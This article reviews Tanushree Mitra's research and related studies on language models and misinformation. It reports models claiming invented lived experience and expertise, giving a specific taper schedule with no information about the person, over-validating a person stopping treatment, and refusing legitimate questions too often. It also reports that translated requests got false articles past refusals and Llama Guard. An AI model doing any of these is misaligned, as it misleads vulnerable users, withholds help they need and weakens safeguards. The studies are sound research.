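# Tanushree Mitra's research on generative AI, large language models and misinformation

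## Mitra's argument about generative AI and online information

Tanushree (Tanu) Mitra is a computer scientist who studies false and misleading information online. Her recent work examines how generative AI, software that produces text, images or other media on request, affects the information people read and the people who check it. She is an associate professor at the University of Washington Information School in Seattle, where she leads the Social Computing and Algorithmic Experiences (SCALE) Lab. With Bill Howe and Chirag Shah, she also founded and directs the university's Center for Responsibility in AI Systems and Experiences (RAISE).

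Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is trained on large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. A hallucination is a false statement that an LLM presents as fact. In an audit, researchers systematically test a system from outside by varying the inputs and measuring what comes out. They use audits because the companies behind search engines, recommendation feeds and chatbots seldom let outsiders examine how these systems work.

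Mitra began by auditing platforms. At Virginia Tech, where she taught computer science from 2017 to 2020, she and her doctoral students Eslam Hussein and Prerna Juneja tested how much misinformation YouTube showed to different kinds of users. Grass (2020), in *Tanu Mitra adds to 'powerhouse' studying misinformation*, reports that a user's gender, age and location had no significant effect on the misinformation in search results for brand-new accounts, but did affect how much misinformation YouTube recommended once an account had a watch history. Juneja and Mitra later audited Amazon for vaccine misinformation.

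Alongside the audits, Mitra built tools for readers, including NudgeCred, which uses design cues to steer people toward credible news while leaving them free to ignore the cues. In *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking*, Juneja and Mitra (2022) interviewed 26 professional fact-checkers from 16 teams. When language models arrived, Mitra turned to auditing them. According to USIEF's profile *Tanushree Mitra*, her current Fulbright-Nehru project develops ways to audit text and image models for cultural bias in the Global South.

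### The steps of the argument

Mitra's argument starts with volume. On her University of Washington page, she writes that generative AI can "mass produce biased, problematic, and value misaligned information at unprecedented scale and speed". This description covers more than false statements, since an answer can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead, for instance by leaving out one side of a dispute. It also covers unintentional falsehoods, such as a hallucination given to a person with an honest question, as well as false text that a propagandist orders in bulk. The abstract of her largest current grant, the National Science Foundation's *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Models on Online Community Information Work*, also mentions the possibility that attackers trick a model into producing false text.

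Mitra calls the people who then have to check this material "information integrity workers". Nielsen (2025), in *Project to help information workers navigate new threats*, names journalists, fact-checkers, humanitarian responders and content moderators among them. The grouping is unusual, since a newspaper reporter and a forum moderator have different employers, deadlines and standards of proof, but all these workers decide whether information is sound enough to pass on or leave up. A person may need an hour to check a paragraph that a model wrote in seconds. Mitra's grant begins with the empirical question of how much this imbalance burdens each profession.

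She also argues that these workers lack suitable software. "The technology has not caught up to help these information workers," she told Nielsen. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) supports her claim, describing a wide gap between research on automated verification and what journalists can use. According to the paper, most verification tools require technical expertise, and researchers publish them as standalone models. The assistant's developers have an interest in reporting this gap, because the tool they designed with a panel of journalists and fact-checkers is meant to address it. Their assistant also suggests that the gap is partly about how tools are delivered, since it brings existing methods for detecting machine-written text and examining web domains into the browser reporters already use.

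Fact-checkers mostly examine claims after they have spread. Mitra proposes that information integrity workers audit generative AI models to find the situations in which they produce false information, so that the workers can prepare before the falsehoods circulate. A health reporter, for example, might ask a chatbot the same question about a new drug in many ways to learn which phrasings produce errors. This would work best against hallucination, where the fault lies in the model and a careful tester can find it. It would help less against deliberate deception, since a propagandist can choose a model nobody has tested or write the falsehood into the prompt. Developers also replace their models every few months, so an audit's findings soon go out of date unless the workers can repeat it cheaply themselves.

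Nielsen opens with a study that listed journalists, news analysts, proofreaders and technical writers among the jobs most at risk from AI, so the technology that adds to these people's work may also take it away. The last step in Mitra's argument is therefore about control. Her team aims for systems that draw on professionals' experience and leave them in control of what the models generate. RAISE similarly aims to develop smaller models that communities can adapt and govern without depending on a large company's service. The reasons for giving people this control are practical as well as ethical. A moderator of a drug-recovery forum knows things about its members that no general-purpose model has been trained to take into account, and an audit designed without that knowledge would probably test for the wrong faults.

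### The CAREER project

Mitra pursues these ideas mainly through a CAREER award, a US National Science Foundation (NSF) grant for early-career academics. It runs from June 15, 2025 to May 31, 2030 and totals $649,971. The NSF pays it in instalments and had committed $370,692 by June 2026. The University of Washington Information School's *Grants & Awards* lists the smaller sum under a different project title, evidently for the same grant. The idea predates the award. In 2024, Google gave Mitra $100,000 to work on tools that would prepare information integrity workers for language models.

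The research plan starts with interviews, surveys and co-design, in which a tool's intended users help to design it. From these, Mitra's team intends to build an "epistemological framework", a systematic account of how model-written text can interfere with people's efforts to establish what is true. The framework should apply across professions, but the team also plans methods for writing guides for individual communities, so that their members can assess and manage the risks they face. These two goals are in tension. A category broad enough to cover both a war-zone relief worker and a newspaper copy desk may be too general to help either decide what to do, so the framework's value will depend on how well the guides turn such categories into specific advice.

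The auditing tools will come after the needs are clear. Mitra wants professionals to be able to probe a model for weaknesses within their ordinary work. Foundry10, a Seattle education and research organization, will also help her team engage local schoolteachers in studying the risks of generative AI in the classroom. The team will offer teachers and students guidance and practical tools for judging whether AI output is accurate. Foundry10 had already given a presentation at RAISE in January 2024 on studies with school educators and students, according to the center's *Talks & events*. The program also includes workshops and webinars for information workers in other countries.

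When Nielsen described the project in September 2025, the framework, guides and tools were all still plans. The published groundwork was older, chiefly *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking*, for which Wolfe and Mitra (2024) interviewed 38 people at 29 fact-checking organizations.

*Follow the Rules (or Not)* (Mittal, Kasson and colleagues, 2026), which Mitra co-wrote, gives some idea of what a community-specific guide would have to contain. The researchers studied five Reddit forums where people recovering from opioid use support one another. They first listed the forums' norms, using the written rules and 61 earlier articles, and compared the best-rated and worst-rated comments on 50 posts to find unwritten norms. They then had a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 write replies to requests for support, and used a second model to judge whether each reply followed each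 norm.

GPT-4 avoided overloading the reader with information in about 85% of cases and offered reassurance in about 60%. But about 35% of its replies broke the norm against telling people what to do, and about 40% offered support that did not match what the person needed. Experts who read the replies also found problems in ones that followed the norms, because GPT-4 sometimes gave people in distress too much validation or too little. Some norms assume a human is replying, because these communities value lived experience, which a model can only imitate.

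A checklist of forum rules would therefore let some harmful replies past a moderator. Mittal and colleagues hope their findings will help communities write more nuanced rules than outright bans or compulsory disclosure, both of which they consider impractical. The replies came from an experiment with a model that is now old, so the percentages are weak evidence of what AI-written comments on Reddit look like in late 2026. The list of norms should stay relevant longer because it describes what the communities want from anyone who answers.

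### Does more text mean more harm?

The best-known objection to worries like Mitra's comes from Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They examined the fears that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to its readers, and judged all of them overblown. They argued that false content was already abundant before language models, and that most people consumed little of it. The heavy consumers were a small minority who sought it out because it suited their politics or their distrust of institutions. In their view, more supply does not increase that demand, and a new falsehood must still compete for attention with everything else online.

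They had similar doubts about quality and tailoring. Propagandists could already produce convincing fakes, and an old photograph with a false caption was often enough. Tailoring messages requires data about the reader and a channel to reach them, and the evidence that targeted political messages change many minds was weak. The disagreement with Mitra is therefore about what limits misinformation. Generative AI removes the limit if it is the cost of production, but changes much less if it is demand or distribution.

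Later measurements support Mitra's premise about volume. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5.1 million webpages from 2019 to 2026 and estimated that in August 2026 about 24% contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. Programs that detect AI text make mistakes, so the researchers combined two of them and corrected for their error rates, partly by running them on pages from before 2022, when almost any detection had to be false.

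Their findings on where AI text appears also give the sceptics some support. The researchers sorted websites by how many well-connected sites link to them. Among the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% among the least central. The two least central groups produced about 79% of the increase, which is roughly what one would expect if cheaply produced text accumulates where few people go. But those groups also hold about 71% of all pages, so the contrast is easy to overstate. Links are also an imperfect guide to readership, since a poorly linked page can still spread through social media.

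More fundamentally, the study counted AI text without checking whether any of it was false. The outer web in this sample includes a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder, and a business doesn't mislead anyone just by using a chatbot to polish its home page. The presence of AI text on a quarter of the web is therefore consistent with either a large rise in misinformation or hardly any. Visokay and colleagues do point out an effect that the 2023 argument about attention leaves out. Developers train new language models on crawled webpages, so a page that almost nobody reads can still influence what a later model writes.

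Elections offer a more direct test, and the evidence from before the 2026 US midterms leans toward the sceptics. For *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden in August. Norden heads work on elections at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. He said that election officials face threats of violence because of misinformation, and that part of this is related to conspiracy theories that AI supports. But when Hendrix asked about the general state of election information, Norden spoke first of the loss of traditional gatekeepers and of a president and administration that repeat falsehoods about elections. He also described cuts to the federal training and information-sharing on which local officials had relied. None of these problems depends on text being easy to produce, since a president's false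 claims reach the whole country whoever drafts them. Norden was giving an expert's judgment three months before the vote, so the interview cannot establish how much AI-made content affected voters.

Mitra's argument could still hold if much of this is true, because it does not require that many people believe the falsehoods. An election office must still respond to a fabricated report that convinces a few dozen callers, and a fact-checker may spend an afternoon on a claim that would have stopped spreading on its own. Mitra is concerned with the workload of verifiers and the sceptics with public belief, which have to be measured differently. Even if a study found that AI changed few votes, officials and journalists could still have spent many hours dealing with false claims.

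The sceptics' case is also weaker for chatbots than for websites and social media. Hendrix notes that millions of people now use chatbots to look up information about elections. If someone asks for the registration deadline and the model hallucinates a wrong date, the error reaches a person who wanted the correct one, and nobody had to compete for that person's attention to deliver it.

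## Myths, stigma and bias in text written by language models

A chatbot's false answer is especially dangerous when it keeps someone from medical treatment. Mitra and her colleagues have studied this risk mainly for opioid use disorder (OUD), a medical condition in which a person's opioid use is harmful and hard to control. According to the US National Center for Health Statistics, overdose deaths involving opioids rose from 49,860 in 2019 to 81,806 in 2022. Doctors can treat OUD with methadone or with buprenorphine, the main ingredient of Suboxone. Both are opioids, but in steady, supervised doses they reduce cravings and withdrawal. Many people nevertheless believe these medicines merely swap one addiction for another, and a patient who believes this may refuse them or stop early.

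Myths about opioid use disorder (OUD) are a practical test of a language model. In these studies, a myth is a widespread belief about OUD or its treatment that contradicts medical evidence. Specialists have catalogued the common ones, so researchers can score a reply against an agreed answer, which is much harder in a political dispute. The test also reflects questions people really ask, since stigma discourages many people with OUD from asking for help in person and they turn to pseudonymous forums and, increasingly, to chatbots.

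### How often GPT-4 repeated the myths

*Online Myths on Opioid Use Disorder* (Mittal, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with Reddit users on five myths about the disorder. Two clinicians and an epidemiologist had identified these myths in earlier research, using social media posts and the medical literature. *MythTriage* (2025), a paper on detecting such myths in online videos, covers eight.

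The researchers started with 150,436 questions people posted on 19 opioid forums between January 2018 and September 2021, before ChatGPT made machine-written comments easy to produce. They kept the 70,149 posts that had comments and at least an average score from voters, and took the top-voted comment on each as the human answer. They gave each post to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, along with the forum's name and description, and told it to comment as an active Reddit user. GPT-3.5 labeled all the replies.

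One of the myths scored was that medication merely replaces one drug with another. GPT-3.5 received a statement of the myth and five example posts, three that promoted it and two that did not, each with its label and a reason. It then decided whether a new reply "actively promotes" the myth and quoted the words that supported its decision. One Reddit user's warning to a person considering methadone, "You'll be addicted. Trust me, stay away pal!", counted as promoting the myth. A separate prompt tested whether a reply countered the myth. A comment that recommended medication and pointed to a website about Suboxone counted as countering it. About 97% of replies from both Reddit and GPT-4 did neither.

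Some comments were hard to classify. One user wrote that the body becomes dependent on methadone and that people stay on it forever, "and that's okay!" GPT-3.5 labeled this as countering the myth, probably because of the approving tone, while the researchers thought the comment promoted it. A doctor might agree with neither, since long-term methadone treatment causes physical dependence, which is different from addiction. GPT-3.5 also had to answer "no" whenever a writer described only personal experience, so an account of someone's own bad years on methadone would not count as promoting a myth, even if it put readers off treatment.

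The table gives the share of replies from each source that promoted or countered each myth.

| Myth | Reddit, promoted | Reddit, countered | GPT-4, promoted | GPT-4, countered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication merely replaces one drug with another | 1.44% | 1.58% | 0.26% | 3.17% |
| OUD is a moral failing, not a treatable disease | 1.24% | 3.02% | 0.11% | 16.54% |
| The goal of treatment is to give up all opioids | 0.22% | 2.84% | 0.09% | 4.77% |
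| Only certain kinds of people become addicted | 2.27% | 1.27% | 0.24% | 2.28% |
| Physical dependence is the same as addiction | 1.32% | 2.73% | 0.10% | 8.39% |

GPT-4 promoted every myth less often than the Reddit commenters did and countered every one more often. Across the five myths, GPT-3.5 identified 4,550 cases of promotion on Reddit and 560 in GPT-4's text.

When GPT-4 did promote a myth, it tended to sound better informed than people did. Mittal and colleagues used another classifier to score, from 0 to 1, how strongly each reply resembled an exchange of knowledge. Replies that promoted the medication myth averaged 0.306 when GPT-4 wrote them and 0.140 when people did. One GPT-4 reply cited "evidence" and described a case study. Readers without medical training may find such a reply harder to dismiss than a stranger's unsupported assurance.

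The exact percentages are less certain than they look. To check GPT-3.5's labels, two of the researchers read 100 randomly chosen replies for each myth and found reasonable agreement. But if replies promoting the medication myth are as rare as they are in the table, a random sample of 100 should contain only about one, too few to measure how well GPT-3.5 finds them. And if GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged one reply in 500, those errors alone would account for most of GPT-4's 0.26%.

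The gap between the sources is more reliable, because the same classifier labeled both. At least one known weakness probably made Reddit look better than it was. GPT-3.5 missed a comment advising someone to go "CT" because it did not recognize the slang for quitting cold turkey. On the other hand, the average post had 12 comments, and the researchers compared GPT-4's answer with only one of them. A forum reader may find a correction in another comment, whereas a chatbot user usually sees a single answer.

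### Harmful replies that contain no myth

A reply can avoid all five myths and still mislead. In the study of forum norms described earlier, Mittal and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 and drew on the same collection of Reddit posts. They found other faults far more often than myths appeared in the comparison with Reddit. About 30% of GPT-4's replies claimed lived experience, and about 35% claimed expertise. In one reply, GPT-4 wrote that it had started on a 2 mg dose that turned out to be a bit high, and told the reader to try less. A classifier for the five myths would miss this hallucination, even though it has medical consequences.

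The prompt may be part of the cause. For the comparison with Reddit, the researchers had told GPT-4 to write as a Reddit user, which makes it more likely to invent personal experiences. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot the same question should see fewer such stories. But a person passing off machine-written comments as their own would give a similar instruction, and forum members could not easily tell that the experiences were fictional.

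The forums expect factual guidance to cite a credible source, but only about 5% of the replies met this expectation, and even these tended to refer vaguely to research in a reputable journal. Missing sources matter more when the advice is specific. When a person said little more than that they were considering tapering off Suboxone, GPT-4 gave a schedule of 2 mg for a week and then 1 mg, and added that most people could finish in two weeks, although it had no information about the person's current dose or history.

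The excessive validation mentioned earlier could also put treatment at risk. When one person wanted to stop taking their medication, GPT-4 called the feeling "completely valid" and did not mention the risks. The clinical experts on the team thought a supporter should have gently asked why the person wanted to stop. Like the myth that medication is just another addiction, GPT-4's reply could encourage a patient to abandon treatment, even though it contains no false claim about medication.

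### Effects on readers' attitudes

Mittal, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma*, tested how such replies affect readers. They recruited US adults who had looked for health information online and randomly assigned them to read GPT-4's replies to OUD questions, Reddit's top-voted comments on the same questions, or nothing. The readers did not know whether a person or a model had written the text. In the larger experiment, 2,141 people finished, and the reading groups saw eight questions with replies in one session. In the smaller one, 107 people finished, and the reading groups saw eight new question-and-reply pairs a day for 14 days.

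Participants used a five-point scale, before and after, to rate their agreement with statements about medication for OUD, people with OUD (for example, whether it would bother the participant to live near someone who had used opioids), and the condition itself, including whether recovery is possible. Higher scores meant less stigma. The table shows the average change in points.

| Attitude toward | Length of exposure | Read nothing | Read Reddit comments | Read GPT-4 replies |
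|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | One session | +0.11 | +0.01 | +0.25 |
| Medication | 14 days | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.44 |
| People with OUD | One session | +0.02 | −0.11 | +0.06 |
| People with OUD | 14 days | −0.42 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| OUD itself | One session | −0.16 | −0.44 | −0.23 |
| OUD itself | 14 days | −0.02 | +0.06 | +0.19 |

GPT-4's replies improved attitudes toward medication. The researchers measured the effect with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups by the spread of their scores. After one session, d was 0.32 compared with reading nothing and 0.50 compared with reading Reddit, which are small to medium effects by the usual convention. After 14 days, the figures were 0.91 and 0.73. These effects are large but imprecise, because only 34 people in each reading group and 39 in the group that read nothing completed the experiment.

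The other attitudes mostly did not improve. After either one session or 14 days, participants who read GPT-4's replies felt no differently about people with OUD than participants who read nothing. After one session, they were slightly more negative about the condition itself than the group that read nothing. After 14 days, they were less negative about it than that group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

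Stigma toward people with OUD rose in every group over the 14 days. Mittal and colleagues suggest that prolonged reading may harden attitudes because people resist attempts to change their minds. That explanation fits poorly with the results, because stigma rose most in the group that read nothing. Taking the survey repeatedly, or chance in a small sample, could explain the increase just as well.

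These results suggest that machine-written text can improve the information on a forum, where popular comments are often worse. In one example, a person who had taken Suboxone for several years worried about having traded one addiction for another. The top-voted comment agreed, although its writer also credited Suboxone with helping them work and save money. GPT-4 replied that the treatment manages the disorder more safely, and that physical dependence differs from addiction. Replies like this may explain why attitudes toward medication improved while other attitudes barely changed. GPT-4's replies also used more optimistic and supportive language, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of better information from that of a kinder tone.

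An attitude survey cannot show whether anyone would start treatment, stay on it or treat a neighbor with OUD differently. The participants came from a general online panel, so the result may not apply to patients deciding about their own care. They took the final survey once the reading had ended, so it is unclear how long the change lasted. People who have just read a series of favorable replies about methadone can also easily guess which survey answer the researchers hope for.

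Participants' written reflections showed a more modest effect than their ratings, which had improved. In the longer experiment, 53 of 102 reflections from the GPT-4 group supported the effectiveness of medication, compared with 46 of 102 from the Reddit group. The myth that medication replaces one drug with another still appeared about as often in both groups, in 38 reflections from the GPT-4 group and 39 from the Reddit group.

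The researchers also warn that GPT-4's replies may harm people who already hold approving attitudes, because the highest scorers tended to score lower after reading them. Some of that drop is probably statistical, since anyone who scores near the top of an imperfect scale is likely to score a little lower the next time. People near the bottom are likewise likely to score higher, and the lowest scorers did.

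A model's reply can reduce readers' stigma toward a medicine such as methadone while using stigmatizing words for the people who take it. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language* reports such language in more than 35% of model answers about alcohol and substance use, although targeted prompts reduced it substantially. The review *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* adds that models use labels such as "addict" more often when the user's question contains them. In the forum study, GPT-4 likewise wrote "addicts" and "clean" when imitating how members talk. Members may use those words jokingly among themselves, but the words read differently when they come from an outsider.

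All three OUD studies used the same 2023 version of GPT-4. A newer model may give more accurate medical information and still agree too readily with a patient who wants to quit treatment, so its myth rate would not reliably indicate its other faults. Repeating the comparison with Reddit should be fairly easy because the researchers released their code and the questions need no updating.

### Prejudice in invented conversations

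Mitra's group had earlier looked for prejudice that ordinary filters miss. In *They are uncultured*, Dammu, Jung and colleagues (2024) had eight models complete a conversation between two colleagues about a job applicant. In some conversations, the colleagues were White and the applicant was Black. In others, the colleagues were Brahmins, historically the priests and teachers at the top of the Indian caste system, and the applicant was a Dalit, from a group long confined to menial work. The opening given to the models mentioned these identities but did not ask for anything offensive. Each model wrote 30 conversations for each of four occupations and both pairs of identities, for a total of 1,920.

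The researchers looked for seven kinds of harm, drawn mostly from social psychology:

- stereotyping the applicant because of their group
- questioning the group's morals
- questioning its competence
- presenting it as a threat to the colleagues' safety or resources
- presenting it as a threat to their values
- treating it as inferior
- reducing the applicant's chance of the job

Some of the text was openly hostile, such as Llama-2-13B's line that Dalits "are not reliable". Other lines sounded considerate, as when a colleague in a conversation written by Orca-2-7B worried that the applicant "might have trouble communicating" with a mostly White team. Perspective API and Detoxify, two widely used tools for detecting toxic language, struggled with this material because the prejudice was often worded politely.

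GPT-3.5-Turbo and all six open models, which included versions of Llama 2, Vicuna, Orca 2 and MPT, produced these harms. All seven produced significantly more harmful content about caste than about race. The eighth model, GPT-4-Turbo, was the exception, but it also labeled the conversations, and its labels may understate the harm in its own writing. Dammu and colleagues checked its labels against those of three human experts on 100 conversations and found accuracy between 76% and 93%, depending on the type of harm.

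The study measures harm to groups, which is separate from falsehood. If a model writes about a fictional manager who prefers not to hire a Dalit, the text is prejudiced but contains no claim that a fact-checker could verify. The study is still relevant to Mitra's argument, which covers biased text as well as false text. The models are now old, and the openings deliberately drew attention to race and caste, so the findings are best read as history. Developers of that period had apparently done more to suppress racism than caste prejudice.

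### Do models still treat non-Western countries worse?

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Mitra's group, tested somewhat newer models for a related imbalance. The researchers built a dataset called GlobalLies from false claims that had circulated in eight regions in 2025. They turned the claims into 440 requests for articles, translated each into eight languages, and made templates in which they could swap one country, city or politician for another. Their main experiments measured how often GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, both released in 2024, agreed to write the false article.

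Both models complied less often with requests about the United States than with requests about most other places. The researchers extended the English test to 195 countries with Llama, which complied with 65.6% of requests about the United States and 65.9% about the United Kingdom, compared with 82.0% about Yemen and 83.3% about Eswatini. Compliance tended to be higher for countries with a lower Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy, although the correlation was modest (−0.355).

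This generation of models therefore still treated countries unequally, but the study does not repeat the caste experiment. It measures whether a model will write a false article, and prejudice may not be the reason for the gap. Llama's training data may have included more about the United States, which would help it recognize falsehoods about that country. Some claims are also more plausible in some places than in others. For example, one template reports two cases of Marburg virus, which is more believable in the several African countries that have had outbreaks than in Australia. The failure rate is high for wealthy countries too, since Llama wrote roughly two-thirds of the false articles even for the United States.

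The language of the request often mattered more than the country. Llama complied with more than 97% of requests in Nepali, whichever region they concerned. GPT-4o wrote 77% of the requested false articles about Cameroon when asked in English, 93% in French and all of them in Urdu. It refused more often in Igbo than in most other languages, possibly because it was less proficient in it.

Safeguards had similar gaps. Llama Guard 3, a program from Meta that screens requests before a model answers them, flagged 42.6% of the English requests as unsafe but only 9.1% of those in Igbo. A propagandist whose request failed in English could often succeed by translating it. Khan and colleagues also had the model search the web for evidence before writing. This cut false articles by as much as 53%, but the model also refused to write many accurate ones, especially about regions for which the search found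 little coverage. Nepali or Nigerian journalists who used such a system would lose help with true stories.

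## How a model's answer depends on who asks and what they ask for

People who know that chatbots make mistakes often ask for reputable sources, an honest statement of uncertainty or several points of view. In *Epistemic Alignment*, a paper Mitra co-wrote, Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that chatbots give users no dependable way to make such requests. Users type their preferences in ordinary words, which the model must interpret, and the interface doesn't show whether the answer complied. Many people therefore copy prompts from others they trust, without evidence that the prompts work. Clark and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the epistemic alignment problem, which arises when a model delivers knowledge too differently from how the user wants it delivered.

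### From philosophy to ten challenges

The framework draws on epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. The philosopher Jeroen de Ridder listed five tasks that good inquiry requires: asking good questions, choosing how to investigate them, recognizing an answer, judging the evidence, and judging whether one has considered the relevant lines of investigation. He worried that people who look something up online can easily believe they have been thorough when they haven't. Clark and colleagues examined what could go wrong at each task when a language model supplies the information.

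The paper describes a user's preferences with three components, E_u = ⟨r_u, p_u, t_u⟩. The first, r_u, is a number from 0 to 1. A user at 0 would rather miss something true than read something false, while a user at 1 wants the fullest coverage and tolerates errors. The second, p_u, ranks possible answers by how well their presentation suits the user. The third, t_u, is a list of yes-or-no choices about aids, such as citations, that help a reader decide how far to rely on the answer. A matching profile, E_s, describes the model's actual behavior, and the problem exists when the distance between the two profiles exceeds an acceptable threshold, d(E_u, E_s) > θ. The notation makes the idea precise, but nobody can calculate the distance yet because the paper does not say how to measure it.

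The ten challenges are more practical:

- giving good answers to people who know no prompting tricks
- refusing, or admitting ignorance, neither too often nor too rarely
- covering a suitable range of viewpoints
- avoiding hedging that hides how well supported each view is
- adapting to the culture or setting that a question assumes
- resolving ambiguous questions
- taking account of the user's needs and expertise
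- avoiding sycophancy, which means agreeing with users to please them
- sending users to a better tool when a language model is unsuitable
- citing sources that exist and support the claim

No single policy on when a model should refuse to answer can suit everybody. A novelist looking for period detail may be happy with a guess, but someone checking whether two medicines interact will not be. A model that answers every question will sometimes give false information, while a cautious one will withhold true information that people need. Clark and colleagues cite research in which safety training made models refuse legitimate questions.

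It is harder to decide which viewpoints a model should include. Wikipedia includes major positions, and minority positions only if they have prominent, identifiable advocates. Clark and colleagues find this rule clear but possibly too restrictive. A model can also err by describing every position in the same neutral tone, which makes a lopsided dispute look balanced. Clark and colleagues want models to explain how much support each position has. Otherwise, a request for "both sides" could make a medical answer worse, for example by presenting a myth about opioid use disorder as a credible alternative view.

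A citation can fail because its source doesn't exist, doesn't support the claim, or supports the claim but is unreliable. A fact-checker who needs to trace every claim to its source would probably notice these failures, but most readers would not. Clark and colleagues point to an experiment in which even random citations increased people's trust in an answer.

### What users and developers had tried

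To see whether users recognize these problems, Clark and colleagues collected 128 custom instructions (standing requests that a chatbot applies to every conversation) from Reddit. GPT-4o labeled the challenges each instruction addressed, and two experts checked the labels. About 92% of the instructions addressed at least one challenge, and 80% addressed several.

Many users tried to switch off the model's default behaviors with lines such as "Skip disclaimers about your expertise level". Others told the model to act as the leading expert in a subject. A third group tried to change the model's settings through the prompt, and one user's coding instructions included "temperature: 0.2". Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, but developers set it in the software, and typing the number into a prompt does not change it. The user could not have learned this from the chatbot's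 answers.

The appearance of all ten challenges supports the framework less strongly than Clark and colleagues think. They gave GPT-4o the list of ten and asked it to find them, so it could not have revealed an eleventh. People who post custom instructions on Reddit are also likely to care more about a chatbot's habits than most users do.

The team then examined what OpenAI and Anthropic had published by early 2025. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, touched on all ten challenges and included an explicit warning against sycophancy. Anthropic's documents covered sycophancy, refusals and invented citations, but had less on hedging and viewpoints. Both companies let users write custom instructions, but neither offered a specific control for citation standards, uncertainty or balance, or a way to confirm that the model had applied a preference. These findings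 date from early 2025, and both companies have released many products since.

Clark and colleagues propose an interface that provides lasting controls for each kind of preference and marks where a preference affected the answer. It would also suggest settings based on a user's habits and explain the downsides of each setting. They have not tested it on users.

Suppose a person who has taken buprenorphine for a year uses such an interface to ask whether they can stop now that they feel well, and adds, "Use reputable medical sources and tell me how sure you are." A faithful answer would explain that relapse is common after people stop, link to the passage of a guideline or trial that supports this, and separate that finding from less settled matters, such as how long treatment should last. It would also ask about the person's dose and history, and refer them to their prescriber for a tapering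 schedule. In the forum study, GPT-4 did none of this when it offered a stranger a two-week taper. The person would still need a way to check the answer, since a model can write "fairly sure" whether or not the evidence warrants it.

### The asker's role

Users also shape answers without stating any preference. In *Who's Asking?*, another study from Mitra's group, Kaur, Ayad and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model answers the same question differently when the wording suggests that the person asking is a patient, a caregiver or a practitioner.

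The researchers began with 10,017 posts from a Reddit forum for people recovering from opioid use. Using language models and manual checks, they identified what people in each role tend to want, how they write and what experiences they mention. They extracted 5,107 questions from the posts and removed personal details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rewrote each question for all three roles, producing 15,321 versions. For example, a question about managing withdrawal might come from someone who cannot sleep on the third day of detox, or from a parent watching a son suffer. The rewritten questions implied the role without using a phrase like "I am a patient". GPT-4.1, whose judgments the researchers checked against human ones, rated 93% of the rewritten questions as humanlike, compared with 96% of real questions to chatbots.

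The five models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model. The table shows how much the models' answers changed on average compared with their answers to the neutral questions, and the share of questions they refused.

| Implied role | Guidance | Emotional support | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8% |
| Patient | −15% | +15% | 15% |
| Caregiver | −23% | +19% | 9% |
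| Practitioner | +1% | −9% | 5% |

Patients and caregivers thus received warmer answers with less guidance. These answers were also easier to read, while those for practitioners were harder. The smaller Llama model refused 38% of patients' questions, but GPT-4o refused hardly any and still gave caregivers 27% less guidance, so refusals cannot fully explain the difference.

The measure that Kaur and colleagues call "knowledge" is a classifier's score of how much guidance a text appears to contain. They did not check whether the guidance was correct. An answer could score lower for dropping three redundant tips or for leaving out a warning about overdose.

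A person in withdrawal may be unable to absorb a long clinical answer, and a short, kind one that names the two most useful steps could serve them better. A caregiver may need to know which symptoms call for an ambulance, and sympathy is no substitute for that. A sensible approach would adapt the tone, order and vocabulary of an answer to the person's role while keeping any fact that affects safety. Currently, a patient who reveals their situation gives up some privacy and may get less guidance in return.

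Kaur and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.3) between supportive language in a question and in its answer. They suggest that such mirroring can build trust but can also reinforce harmful beliefs. A single exchange is not enough to judge the extent of these effects.

### Opinions over a longer conversation

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which Mitra co-wrote, followed people and a chatbot through a debate. The researchers recruited 266 US adults and assigned each person one of 50 disputed topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Participants first rated their agreement and explained their view.

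One group then read a fixed statement of the opposite view and could search the web. The other two groups spent at least ten minutes and five messages debating GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against them. In one of these groups, GPT-4o also received the participant's age, occupation, general opinions and initial argument. Afterward, participants rated their agreement again, and the researchers prompted GPT-4o to give its own rating based on the conversation. The table shows the average size of the change, in either direction, on a five-point scale.

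| Group | Participants | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Neither chatbot moved people significantly more than the fixed statement did. GPT-4o itself moved much further than they did. In the standard debates, the average distance between the two sides fell from 3.46 points to 1.71, mostly because GPT-4o moved toward neutral. Participants noticed the gap narrowing but underestimated how much. Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalization amplified the shifts on both sides, but with just over 80 people per group, the 0.29-point difference between the two chatbots could be due to chance.

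They also single out personal stories as especially likely to change a stance, but GPT-4o changed its stance after 40% of the messages that contained a personal story and 41% of those that used logical argument.

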